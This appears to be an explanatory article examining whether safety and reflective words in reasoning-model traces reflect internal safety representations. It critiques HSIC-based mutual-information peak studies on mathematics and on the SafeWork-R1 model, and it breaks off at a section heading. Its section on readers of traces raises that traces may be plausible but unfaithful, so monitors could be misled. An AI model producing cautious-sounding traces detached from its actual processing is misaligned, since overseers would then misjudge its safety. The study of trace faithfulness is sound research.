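# Do safety words and self-reflective words in reasoning models reflect internal safety representations or learned wording?

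## What the question is and what would answer it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long passage of intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. When a request is risky, the trace often mentions harm, law or permission, and in many cases the model then refuses. Researchers disagree about whether these remarks indicate that the model internally represents the request as dangerous, or whether the model learned the wording in training and produces it wherever similar text would contain it.

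In an invented example, a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's wireless network without the password, and the model's reasoning trace reads: "The user wants access to a network. Wait, it belongs to someone else, so this could be illegal. Better to suggest asking the neighbour." The model then declines and makes that suggestion. "Wait" is a self-reflective token, a word that reads as pausing, doubting or checking. "Illegal" is a safety-related token, a word that reads as attention to harm or rules. If a person wrote those sentences, they would be fair evidence that the person had noticed a problem and drawn a conclusion from it. They are weaker evidence when a model writes them, because training on thousands of similar traces could produce the same sentences even without anything that could be called noticing. Measurements of the model's internals might settle the question, which was prompted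 in part by the claim in *SafeWork-R1* (2025) that such measurements surge at words like "legal" and "unauthorized".

### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the whole sequence so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one token and appends it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ stands for appending. The same loop produces the reasoning trace and the answer, and only the tokens carry information from one step to the next. (Real systems store intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens.) So once "Wait" appears in the trace, it is part of the input to every later step, regardless of why the model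 produced it.

In a single step, the model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token position. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), each layer of a standard model adds to the vector it receives: hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ. The term aₗ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions (earlier ones, in models of this kind), and mₗ comes from a small network that transforms the vector at its own position. The starting point, h₀, is a stored vector for the token at that position.

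After the last layer comes the choice of the next word. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, give the usual formula, p = softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, the product of a row with the hidden state h (plus a constant from b) is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model is about to write "illegal" with probability 0.9, then h must be a vector that gives "illegal" a high score, and anyone who has W and b can work this out from h. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) puts the general point as an inequality:

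H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Here R is the final hidden state, S is the set of scores, Ẑ is the top-scoring token, Z is whatever one wants to predict, and H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once R is known. The scores are computed from the state, so the state contains at least as much information as they do. However, when the software samples the next token at random, the state determines only the probability of each token.

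Vocabulary also shapes hidden states at the input, because the position that receives "illegal" starts from the stored vector for that word. Finding something related to law in the last layer just before "illegal" therefore shows only what the architecture guarantees. Middle layers are less constrained. W can give a rough reading of them, but only if they use the same format as the last layer, which they may not. A hidden state in any layer would be informative if it contained information about the harmfulness of the request, or about the coming refusal, that the neighbouring words do not already supply.

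### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Most of the evidence comes from a few tools, including linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether the model will refuse, from the model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is trained separately, after the model. A successful probe therefore shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

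A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the state from them. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt state, as well as feature activity, which keeps most features at zero for any given token. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, but a feature named "illegality" might respond to the topic or only to the word.

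Steering adds a vector v to the model's hidden states during generation: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice of v is the average hidden state on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers. If the model refuses more often as α grows, that is evidence that the direction v influences refusal, though the added vector may also disturb other things.

### Three things the words might be

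The words may accompany an internal assessment of harm that shapes the answer. "Assessment" here means only one or more hidden states that vary with the harmfulness of the request and influence how the model responds. It does not imply awareness. In the wireless example, the hidden states around "Wait" would encode that the request is harmful, and both the word "illegal" and the refusal would depend on those states.

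Alternatively, the words may be a learned style. In that case, the training data included many traces in which "Wait" and "this could be illegal" follow requests that look a certain way, and the model continues the pattern. The hidden states at those positions would encode the upcoming phrase and little else of interest. If the training traces had used a different stock phrase, that phrase would appear in the same places.

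Another possibility is that the model assesses the request elsewhere, most obviously while processing the prompt, and that the safety words have little effect on its answer. By the last token of the prompt, its hidden states may already encode that the request is harmful. Attention lets every later position draw on those states, so they could lead directly to a refusal. Deleting "Wait, this could be illegal" from the trace would then leave the answer unchanged.

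These possibilities can occur together. A model may produce the phrase purely as style, but once the phrase is part of the input, it may still make a refusal more likely, just as it might if somebody else had typed it. The words would then affect the answer without reflecting any earlier assessment. Self-reflective and safety-related tokens may also behave differently within one trace. The words may not even function in the model according to their English meaning. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something else, which later steps use in a way that no reader would guess.

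### What would count as evidence

The term "internal safety representations" needs a careful definition, because machine-learning papers often call any intermediate vector a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a stricter usage. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. Similarly, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that a system can share a great deal of information with something in its environment without having any state that stands for that thing in its processing. *Use and usability* (2026) questions whether information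 counts as a representation if it never reaches the parts of the system that produce behaviour.

For the experiments, the question can be split into three claims, from weakest to strongest: safety information can be decoded from the hidden states, this information is independent of wording, and the model causally uses it.

A property is decodable if it can be predicted from the hidden states. The underlying quantity is mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), the amount by which knowing the hidden states Y reduces uncertainty about the property X. Evidence that refusal is decodable would be a probe that predicts it on new prompts clearly better than chance and better than a probe trained on randomly assigned labels, which shows how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Repeated failure across layers and kinds of probe would count against decodability. A single failure would be weak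 evidence, since the information may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot reach. Success would not distinguish between the possibilities above, because all of them allow it, including the purely stylistic one. If certain words tend to precede refusals, and the hidden states encode those words, then refusal is decodable.

A detector that checks for a single word can score well, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests and answers 100 others, and "illegal" occurs in 90 of the refused traces and 10 of the answered ones. A detector for that word classifies 180 of the 200 traces correctly. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random refused trace above a random answered one (with ties counting half), is 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. On the 100 traces that contain the word, the detector gives every trace the same score, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. A hidden-state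 probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on the full set may also be detecting only the word, and testing it on just those 100 traces would check this. "Illegal" is a lexical cue here, meaning a word or phrase that co-occurs with a property and can stand in for it in a measurement.

Independence of wording is the claim that the hidden states add something to such cues. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to measure the addition. They train one probe on a baseline B, for instance the identity of the word, and another on B together with the hidden state, and take the difference in performance:

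gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The second probe also has access to B, so the hidden state isn't penalized for lacking information the word already supplies. A clear gain supports the claim. So does a probe whose score still tracks the request's harmfulness when the wording changes, for example when a paraphrase removes "illegal" from a trace on a dangerous request, or when an experimenter inserts "illegal" into a trace about baking. It counts against the claim if the score follows the inserted word, or if a classifier that sees only the text does just as well.

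Hidden states cannot be strictly "independent of wording", because the model computes them from the text and they cannot contain more information about the request than the whole text does. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain version but is useless to a reader without the key. They therefore measure usable information, meaning what a limited family of predictors can extract. A claim that hidden states add something beyond wording is always relative to a baseline, and beating a count of phrases establishes more than beating a single word. Strengthening the baseline helps only up to a point, because a good enough text classifier will itself detect that the request is harmful, and a probe's failure to beat it would not show that the model lacks an assessment.

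The strongest claim is that the model causally uses the information. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which one can use to find one's way or to mop up spilled milk, but mopping doesn't use what is printed on it. Similarly, to support the claim, disturbing a hidden state must change the answer in a way that fits the state's supposed content. Erasing the harm direction should make the model comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. A random vector of the same size should do neither, and the output should stay coherent. A standard way to erase a direction w is to subtract the part of the state h that lies along it, h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If the answers do not change, that is evidence against the claim, but it is not decisive. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold the same information in several places,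 so one copy can still affect the answer after another is erased.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) argues that inspecting the weights of a good probe cannot replace an intervention, because the features that the probe weights most heavily need not be the ones the model relies on. A state may also influence the output even though a probe recovers little from it, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues for models that process images. The claims are therefore ordered by how much each would establish, and a state shown to have a causal role is not always easy to decode.

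Interventions in different places test different things. Deleting or replacing "Wait, this could be illegal" tests the influence of the text. Altering the hidden states at those positions without changing the text tests the influence of whatever else the states contain. If the model finished assessing the request by the end of the prompt, it should still refuse after either change, but it should stop refusing if the prompt's own hidden states are altered. If the words are a matter of style but still influence the later steps, editing them should change the answer, while erasing harm information from the hidden states before them should change very little.

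### Why it matters to people who read traces

Developers, outside evaluators and automated monitors read traces partly to judge whether a model is safe. Levy and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects the process that produced the output, and they worry that orderly reasoning text gives readers unwarranted confidence in high-stakes settings. If safety words accompany a real assessment, a reader can treat them as a useful, if imperfect, indicator, and their absence from a trace on a dangerous request is a reason for concern. If they are just style, counting them mostly measures what was in the training data, and a developer who rewards cautious-sounding traces may get more cautious prose without more cautious behaviour. If the model makes its assessment outside the trace, it may refuse reliably while the trace is a poor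 guide to when it will refuse, and a monitor would do better to examine the hidden states at the prompt.

A stylistic cue can still predict refusals well on familiar requests, so it is easy to mistake for a sign of an internal safety representation. It could fail on unfamiliar requests, such as a harmful request in innocent language or a harmless one full of alarming words, because the link between wording and behavior in training may not hold there.

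## Mutual information with the correct answer, measured token by token

The claim that hidden states change in an informative way at certain safety words builds on an earlier result about mathematics, where every problem has a correct answer to measure against. In a June 2025 paper, later accepted at NeurIPS, Qian and colleagues estimated how strongly a reasoning model's hidden state at each token depended on the correct answer. The estimate stayed low for most of a trace and jumped at a few tokens, where the models tended to write words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The safety version uses the same measure with a safe answer in place of the correct one, so any weakness in the measure affects both results.

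### The experiment

Five of the six models were ones that the company DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on traces from its R1 reasoning model. The sixth was QwQ-32B, from the Qwen team. The researchers drew 100 problems at random from the training portion of MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions, and had each model write a trace for each problem. At every step t they saved the last-layer hidden state hₜ, the vector from which the model picks the t-th token. They also ran the reference answer through the same model and saved a last-layer hidden state for it, h_y. (In the NeurIPS version of the paper, the reference answer includes the worked solution.)

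Comparing hₜ with h_y at every step gives a curve m₁, m₂, …, with one value per token. A step is an MI peak if

mₜ > Q₃ + 1.5 · IQR

where a quarter of the values in the trace lie above Q₃, a quarter lie below Q₁, and IQR = Q₃ − Q₁. This is a textbook rule for outliers. It flagged between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps, depending on the model.

| Reasoning model | Peaks per trace | Steps per trace | Share of steps | Mean value, counterpart → reasoning model | Peak height, counterpart → reasoning model |
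|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.57 | 507.97 | 0.51% | 2.20 → 3.30 | 2.63 → 2.75 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.54 | 511.03 | 4.80% | 0.09 → 0.13 | 3.36 → 4.52 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.30 | 510.09 | 3.59% | 1.31 → 3.35 | 2.65 → 3.08 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.82 | 511.22 | 2.12% | 1.77 → 4.04 | 2.55 → 2.60 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 16.60 | 512.00 | 3.24% | 0.04 → 0.06 | 2.43 → 3.29 |
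| QwQ-32B | 5.41 | 489.80 | 1.10% | – | – |

The last two columns compare each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. For DeepSeek's models, the counterpart is the model DeepSeek started from, but the Qwen team has not disclosed the starting point of QwQ-32B. "Peak height" is the average distance between a trace's peaks and its median, in units of IQR. The values in both columns are higher for the reasoning model in all five pairs, so Qian and colleagues suggest that the peaks may stem from training for reasoning. They repeated the comparison for two of the pairs on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Peak height rose all four times, most clearly for the Llama-8B pair on GPQA, from 3.52 to 4.08.

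The researchers recorded the top-scoring token for each peak vector to find out what the peaks had in common. In the four models that DeepSeek had built from general-purpose models, "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay" came up often. In QwQ-32B, the frequent tokens were "To", "the", "we" and "Let", which are harder to read as reflection. The researchers call the words at the peaks "thinking tokens" and argue that the models depend on them to reason well.

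### Working HSIC by hand

Mutual information between vectors with thousands of entries is hard to estimate, so the study used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) in its place. HSIC starts from n paired samples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and tests whether samples that are close together in X also tend to be close together in Y. Closeness comes from a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

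The kernel equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart counts as far. Applying the kernel to every pair of x's gives an n × n matrix K_X, and the y's give K_Y in the same way. The next step is to centre each matrix, which means subtracting from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adding back the average of the whole matrix. HSIC is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred matrices, divided by (n − 1)². In matrix notation:

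HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)², with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

Four pairs of binary values are enough to see how this behaves. Let X = (0, 0, 1, 1) and let Y be identical to X. Two equal values have similarity 1, and two different values have similarity c = exp(−1/(2σ²)), so both kernel matrices are

```
1  1  c  c
1  1  c  c
c  c  1  1
c  c  1  1
```

Every row, every column and the whole matrix have the same average, (1 + c)/2. Centring therefore turns each 1 into (1 − c)/2 and each c into −(1 − c)/2. All sixteen products of matching entries equal (1 − c)²/4, their sum is 4(1 − c)², and n − 1 is 3, which gives

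HSIC = 4(1 − c)² / 9

At σ = 1, c is about 0.607 and HSIC is about 0.069. At σ = 10, c is about 0.995 and HSIC is about 0.000011. If Y is (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, knowing X doesn't help predict Y. Eight of the products are positive, eight are negative, and HSIC is 0 at every bandwidth.

In this example, HSIC distinguishes whether X and Y are dependent or independent, but its size doesn't measure how much information they share. When Y equals X, the mutual information is exactly 1 bit, yet HSIC changes by a factor of about 6,000 between the two bandwidths. Stretching the data has the same effect as shrinking σ, so HSIC also depends on the scale of a model's hidden states.

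This makes the mean values in the table hard to compare. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averages 4.04 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B averages 0.06. It's hard to believe that the larger model's states hold only 1/67 as much information about the answers. A difference in scale is a more likely cause. Qian and colleagues chose σ by searching values from 50 to 400, but they don't state what the search optimised.

The averages above 1 are also puzzling because the printed formula cannot produce them. With a Gaussian kernel, the diagonal of each centred matrix adds up to at most n − 1, so HSIC cannot exceed 1. The software may compute a normalised variant of HSIC, since some of these can exceed 1, but the paper does not describe one.

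In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) reused the implementation and obtained peak values around 3, which also exceed the limit. They ran three of the same DeepSeek models on 200 problems each in grade-school mathematics, programming, logic and common sense. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they also varied the bandwidth, σ. On the logic problems, the share of traces with at least one peak was 41.5% at σ = 10, zero at 25 and 50, 22% at 100 and 60.5% at 200. On mathematics, it rose from 52% to 94% over the same range. The model and its traces were the same each time, so the experimenter's choice of bandwidth determined whether many of the traces had any peaks.

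### The missing sample

HSIC needs a sample of pairs. The example in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine learning library, compares ten rows of X with ten matching rows of Y and returns a single number. But for one mathematics problem at one step, hₜ and h_y are a single pair, and with n = 1 the formula divides zero by zero. Qian and colleagues nevertheless plot a separate curve for each problem, without explaining what the samples are.

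The samples could be the 100 problems. The estimate at step 40, for example, would pair each problem's fortieth hidden state with the same problem's answer state. This would be an ordinary use of HSIC, but it would produce one curve for the whole set of problems, and step 40 of one trace has little in common with step 40 of another.

The samples could also be the coordinates of the vectors, with the first number in hₜ paired with the first in h_y, the second with the second, and so on. This does give a curve for each problem. It is also compatible with the description by Yauw and colleagues, who mention following the earlier implementation on a 512-dimensional subsample of the hidden state but don't specify what the samples are either. On this reading, the measure is a kind of resemblance between two vectors. A high value means that coordinates with similar values in hₜ tend to have similar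 values in h_y.

A hidden state can resemble the correct answer's vector without carrying information about the answer. For a single problem the correct answer is fixed, so its entropy H(y) is 0, and its mutual information with the hidden state is also 0. A hidden state can reduce uncertainty about the answer only across many problems with different answers. *Pointwise HSIC* (Yokoi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) derives a measure for individual pairs from HSIC, in the same way that pointwise mutual information is derived from mutual information. The measure scores how strongly one pair goes together, given a model of how pairs in general behave, whereas plain HSIC gives no score for a single pair.

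A simple and useful check, whatever the samples are, would be to replace h_y with the state for a different problem's answer and redraw the curve. If the curve still peaked at the same steps, the peaks would have little to do with the correct answer to the original problem. Qian and colleagues report no such test.

### How unusual a peak is

The outlier rule compares a trace only with itself, so it flags outliers even in noise. If the values were independent draws from a normal distribution, the rule would flag about 0.35% of them, or 1.8 steps in a trace of 512. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 2.57 flagged steps. Distributions with a longer upper tail produce more outliers. For an exponential distribution, the rule would flag about 4.8% of values, which matches the highest rate in the study (R1-Distill-Llama-8B).

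Peak height can also be compared with noise. A step must lie far above the median to count as a peak, so even noise produces high peaks. Their average height is about 2.2 for normal noise and 3.0 for exponential noise. Most values in the table fall between 2.4 and 3.4, and only R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at 4.52, is well above that range. This does not show that the curves are noise, since consecutive steps of a trace are not independent draws. But neither the number of peaks nor their height is enough to establish that something special happens at those steps.

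The words at the peaks are better evidence, because random steps would not favour particular words. But interpreting them requires knowing how common each word is in the traces as a whole, since "So", "Let" and "The" are frequent in any mathematical writing and would turn up at many randomly chosen steps. Qian and colleagues count the words at peaks but do not compare those counts with the words' overall frequencies.

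The traces also appear to be incomplete. Average lengths run from 490 to 512 tokens, and the average for R1-Distill-Llama-70B is 512.00, which suggests that generation stopped at a 512-token limit, though the paper doesn't mention one. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on competition problems, and Yauw and colleagues allowed two of their models up to 4,096 tokens on much easier problems. The curves may therefore cover mainly the openings of traces, where a model restates the problem and plans an approach, and where "Okay", "So" and "Let" are natural words. If so, the observation that peaks are scattered over the entire reasoning process would apply only to its beginning.

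### What the words at the peaks show

Decoding the peak vectors into words adds less information than it seems to, because the model uses the last-layer state to score the next word. Finding that the peak vectors decode to "Wait" is therefore the same observation as finding that the model tends to write "Wait" at the peaks.

The peaks might even come from wording. The paper doesn't specify which token of the reference answer supplies h_y. If it is the last token, h_y is the state from which the model predicts what follows a finished solution, quite possibly the start of a new sentence. It could then resemble every state in the trace from which the model is about to start a sentence, and words like "So", "Let" and "Wait" would peak without any increase in information about the answer. Nobody has tested this conjecture directly.

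Some of the reported words suggest that the measure responds to the form of the answer. On MedQA, the peaks included "Admin", "Perform", "She" and "He". The first two look like the beginnings of answer options such as "Administer fluids" or "Perform a biopsy". Yauw and colleagues found "True" and "False" among the peak words in logic, where the reference answers were templated sentences about truth values. They also found "Option" among the peak words in multiple-choice questions on common sense. None of these words expresses reflection. One would expect such words at the peaks if hₜ comes to resemble h_y whenever the model is about to use the answer's vocabulary.

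Bandwidth affects which words appear at the peaks as well as the number of peaks. In the main text, Yauw and colleagues describe a shift towards words like "So" and "Let" at wide bandwidths, and their breakdown shows it for logic, common sense and, in part, programming. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics, however, the three most frequent peak tokens were punctuation marks, spaces, line breaks or digits at every bandwidth from 10 to 200. Qian and colleagues also found such tokens at their peaks, and removed punctuation and single characters before using the peak words in one experiment. This left fifteen words, including "I", "If" and "To" alongside "Hmm" and "Wait".

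The tokens that peak also change from run to run. Yauw and colleagues had each model solve the same mathematics problems three times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, then divided the number of peak tokens common to all three runs by the number that peaked in any of them. The average was 0.28 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 0.23 for the 7B model and 0.09 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The most stable peaks were "First", "Okay" and a line break, which were stock openings that began nearly every trace.

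### Peaks and the layers below

All of these measurements use the last layer, where the hidden state is most closely tied to the next word. Yauw and colleagues added a second measure to see how a model arrives at the words where mutual information peaks. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. They then compared these probabilities with those at the last layer using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They counted a token as "deep" if the divergence settled below 0.5 only in roughly the last 15% of the layers.

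Between 63% and 94% of peak tokens were deep, depending on the model and the type of problem. The researchers conclude that, among the tokens that need a lot of computation, the peaks pick out those relevant to the answer. However, between 46% and 76% of all tokens were deep, so a random selection would also have contained many. In most cases, peak tokens do seem to be deep more often than tokens overall, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the peak-token figures alone. Depth also describes the point at which the model settles on its next word. Since HSIC was computed only from the last layer, the result does not show that any earlier layer contains information about the correct answer.

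### Reasoning models and their counterparts

If the peaks were only an artefact of HSIC, one might expect them equally in models without reasoning training. The rise in both columns of the table therefore gives limited support to Qian and colleagues. The support is limited because the mean depends on the scale of the hidden states, which further training can change. The researchers also cite a rise in the standard deviation of the curves, but relative to the mean, the curves became steadier in four of the five pairs. In the Qwen-32B pair, for example, the standard deviation rose from 0.51 to 0.60 while the mean more than doubled.

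Peak height doesn't have this problem, because dividing by the IQR removes the scale. It increased in every pair, by more than 1 for Llama-8B but only by 0.05 for Qwen-32B. The paper's table has no error bars.

The texts also differed, because each model wrote its own trace, and models trained on R1's output use "Wait" and "Hmm" far more than ordinary models do. If mutual information is always high at such words, a model that writes more of them will have more peaks in its curve, even if both models process the same sentence in the same way. Running both models on the same trace would separate a change in hidden states from a change in style.

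### The theorems and the correct answers

Qian and colleagues support their reading with two theorems about p_e, the probability that the model's answer is wrong:

p_e ≥ [H(y) − S − H_b(p_e)] / log(|Y| − 1)

p_e ≤ ½ [H(y) − S]

with S = I(y; h₁) + I(y; h₂ | h₁) + … + I(y; h_T | h₁, …, h_{T−1})

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct answer before seeing the hidden states, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and H_b(p_e) is the entropy of an event with probability p_e. S is the information about the answer in all the trace's hidden states taken together. Both bounds fall as S grows. The argument is that peaks raise S and so make a correct answer more likely.

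But each term of S counts only the information a state adds to the states before it. If the states at steps 10 and 50 both identified the answer completely, both would appear as peaks when measured separately, but step 50 would add nothing to S. The height of a peak therefore doesn't indicate how much that step adds to S.

A deeper flaw in the upper bound is that its proof takes p_e to be the error of an ideal predictor, one that reads the hidden states and always chooses the most probable answer. The model itself may do much worse. If the correct answer is the result of a coin toss, the hidden states encode it perfectly, and the model always outputs the opposite, then H(y) and S are both 1 bit and the theorem's upper bound on the error is 0, but the actual error is 1. The lower bound, a version of Fano's inequality, does hold for any model. It only limits how low the error can be, so more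 information makes a low error possible without making it likely. In the NeurIPS version, the researchers add the caution that the total information has an upper limit and that longer traces may accumulate noise that hurts the answer.

A model can reason its way to correct answers without any MI peaks. In tests by Yauw and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 188 of 200 grade-school problems in all three runs, and on 99 of those 188, none of its traces had a peak. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had peaks on 98% of the problems but solved only 58% of them consistently, though comparing the models is risky because the bandwidths differed. Within each model, the problems it always solved did not have clearly more stable peaks than the rest (p-values between 0.07 and 0.31).

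The same paper also claims that reliably solved problems have fewer and weaker peaks than problems with a "lucky" solution, but its appendix contradicts this. A problem counted as reliably solved only if at least one peak recurred in all three runs, while 99 of the 120 "lucky" problems for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had no peaks. For that model, at least, the difference must be in the opposite direction, largely because of how the groups were defined.

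### Suppressing and recycling the peak words

Two kinds of experiment go beyond correlation. In one, Qian and colleagues stopped the models from writing certain thinking tokens by setting their probability to zero, then measured accuracy on sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell considerably as they blocked more of these tokens, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little or no effect.

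The comparison is uneven because "So", "Let" and "Since" are common words, while a mathematics solution never needs most of the more than 100,000 tokens in these models' vocabularies. A model that cannot write those three words has to reword many of its sentences. A fairer control would block words that are just as common but rarely coincide with peaks in mutual information. The paper does not describe matching the blocked words for frequency.

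Accuracy also did not decline steadily. It sometimes recovered as the researchers blocked more words, and they noticed that the models used substitutes, such as "But wait" when "Wait" was unavailable. They take these fluctuations as further evidence that thinking tokens are important. The substitution suggests that the model's tendency to pause or change course at that point does not depend on one exact token. The experiment does not show whether an internal state behind this tendency contains information about the answer, because it changes the text and does not measure HSIC.

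The second experiment, Representation Recycling, does act on hidden states. A chosen layer ℓ processes its own output once more before passing it on:

h′_ℓ = TF_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where TF_ℓ is the computation that layer ℓ performs. The later layers then continue from h′_ℓ. The researchers applied this at a middle or upper layer and report better accuracy on all three problem sets they tried. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME24, a set of competition problems, the relative gain was 20%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a model that had solved ten would have needed just two more for a gain of that size.

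The researchers collected thinking tokens from the MATH problems beforehand and triggered recycling, the extra pass, whenever the model wrote one of them. They could not trigger it at measured peaks, because measuring a peak requires a reference answer, which is not available when a model works on a new problem. They report no comparison with recycling at other frequent words. The gain is evidence that extra processing at certain words can help. It would be evidence about the information in the peaks only if the same processing helped less at other words.

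A related method appends a thinking token when the model has finished and lets it continue up to a fixed number of tokens. With this method, R1-Distill-Llama-8B did better on two easier problem sets, but on AIME24 it outperformed the unmodified model only beyond 6,144 tokens. The added word can have this effect purely as text.

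## The safety version of the mutual-information result

In July 2025, a month after the mathematics paper, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *SafeWork-R1*, a report on a reasoning model of the same name that accepts images as well as text. Three of the mathematics paper's researchers (Chen Qian, Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao) also worked on this model. One section of the report repeats the mathematics paper's measurement with a safe answer in place of the correct one. The curves again had sharp peaks, which the researchers call Safety MI Peaks. The words at the peaks included "Always", "Unauthorized", "Legal", "Safety" and "Remember". The researchers take this as a sign that the model encodes safety-relevant signals internally at those words.

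### The experiment

The laboratory built its flagship model from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same way. It first trained both on examples of long written-out reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which automatic judges score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One judge, the Safety Verifier, sorts answers into six classes: safe with refusal, safe with warning, safe without risk, unsafe, unnecessary refusal and illogical completion. It was right 85.7% of the time on the laboratory's own test set.

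The researchers collected reference answers by giving GPT-4o a varied set of safety-related queries and keeping the answers that the Safety Verifier judged safe. They presumably dropped the queries that GPT-4o answered unsafely. For the rest, they estimated the mutual information between the reasoning model's hidden states at each step and the reference answer. They cite Qian and colleagues for the method, which estimates mutual information with HSIC and finds the peaks with an outlier rule.

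The description omits the number of queries, the layer, the kernel bandwidth and the number of peaks. It also doesn't specify whether the curves stop at the end of the reasoning trace or continue into the final answer. This matters for words like "Always" and "Remember", which sound like advice to a user and may therefore come from the answer. In the laboratory's showcase example, a user shares a picture of a snowboarder doing a trick in a city and asks how to improve balance and control. The advice "Always wear protective gear" appears in the model's answer, not in the excerpt from its trace.

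The word counts all come from versions of the 7B model. The introduction to *SafeWork-R1* presents the peaks as evidence about the flagship, but the document gives no word counts for the flagship.

### How the peak words change with training

The researchers compared peak words across training regimes, focusing on a stage they call safe-and-efficient training. In this stage, the judges reward safe answers, and on general tasks the algorithm also rewards shorter responses. It splits the sampled responses to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Each response in the shorter half gains (α/2) times the average reward of the longer half, and each response in the longer half loses (α/2) times its own reward. The laboratory set α to 0.05, so a short response gains 0.02 if the longer ones average a reward of 0.8.

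With this training, the words "Avoid", "Professional" and "Legal", among others, appeared at the peaks for the first time, and "Remember" and "Always" became more frequent there. In a second comparison, the model trained for efficiency had fewer transition words such as "However" and "But" at its peaks, and more words such as "Avoid" and "Remember", than a model trained without the efficiency objective. The researchers suggest that transition words may lead a response away from caution, and that training for efficiency produces clearer and safer phrasing.

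These frequencies can change even if the relationship between words and peaks stays the same. Suppose a model writes "Avoid" 100 times in a set of traces, and 20 of those fall on peaks. After training, it writes "Avoid" 300 times, and 60 fall on peaks. The count at the peaks has tripled, but the chance that any given "Avoid" is a peak is still 20%. This may well have happened, because the researchers noticed in a manual review of adversarial conversations that their model tended to include more risk warnings and cautionary statements. Similarly, a model that has learned to reason briefly has fewer occasions to write "However". Dividing each word's count at the peaks by its overall count would separate changes in how often the model uses a word from changes in how often that word falls on a peak, but the researchers don't report this ratio.

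The interpretation also depends heavily on what the words mean in English. In the mathematics study, "But" was one of the thinking tokens that the researchers used to prolong reasoning and improve answers. In the safety study, they treat a decline in "But" at the peaks as an improvement. Both views could be right because the tasks differ, but the mutual-information values don't support one over the other.

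### Measurements and inferences

The researchers used their HSIC-based estimate to measure how strongly hidden states depended on safe reference answers. They also examined which words occurred where the estimate was high and how those words changed with training. They infer that where the estimate peaks, the model encodes safety signals and spontaneously focuses on safety concepts, and that this focus steers the following text towards a safer response. They hedge these inferences with verbs like "suggests" and "implies".

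The claim about steering is causal, but the experiment did not test it by altering anything at the peaks. A model may also settle on refusal before it writes any safety word. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora predicted refusal from the hidden state at the first token of the trace with an AUROC of at least 0.85.

A more basic problem with the claim about encoding is that every reference answer in the experiment is labelled "safe". A label that never varies, like the correct answer to a single mathematics problem, has no mutual information with any hidden state. The experiment therefore cannot measure information about whether an answer is safe. The peaks may instead reflect other properties of the reference answers, such as topic, length or wording.

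### The shared vocabulary of safe answers

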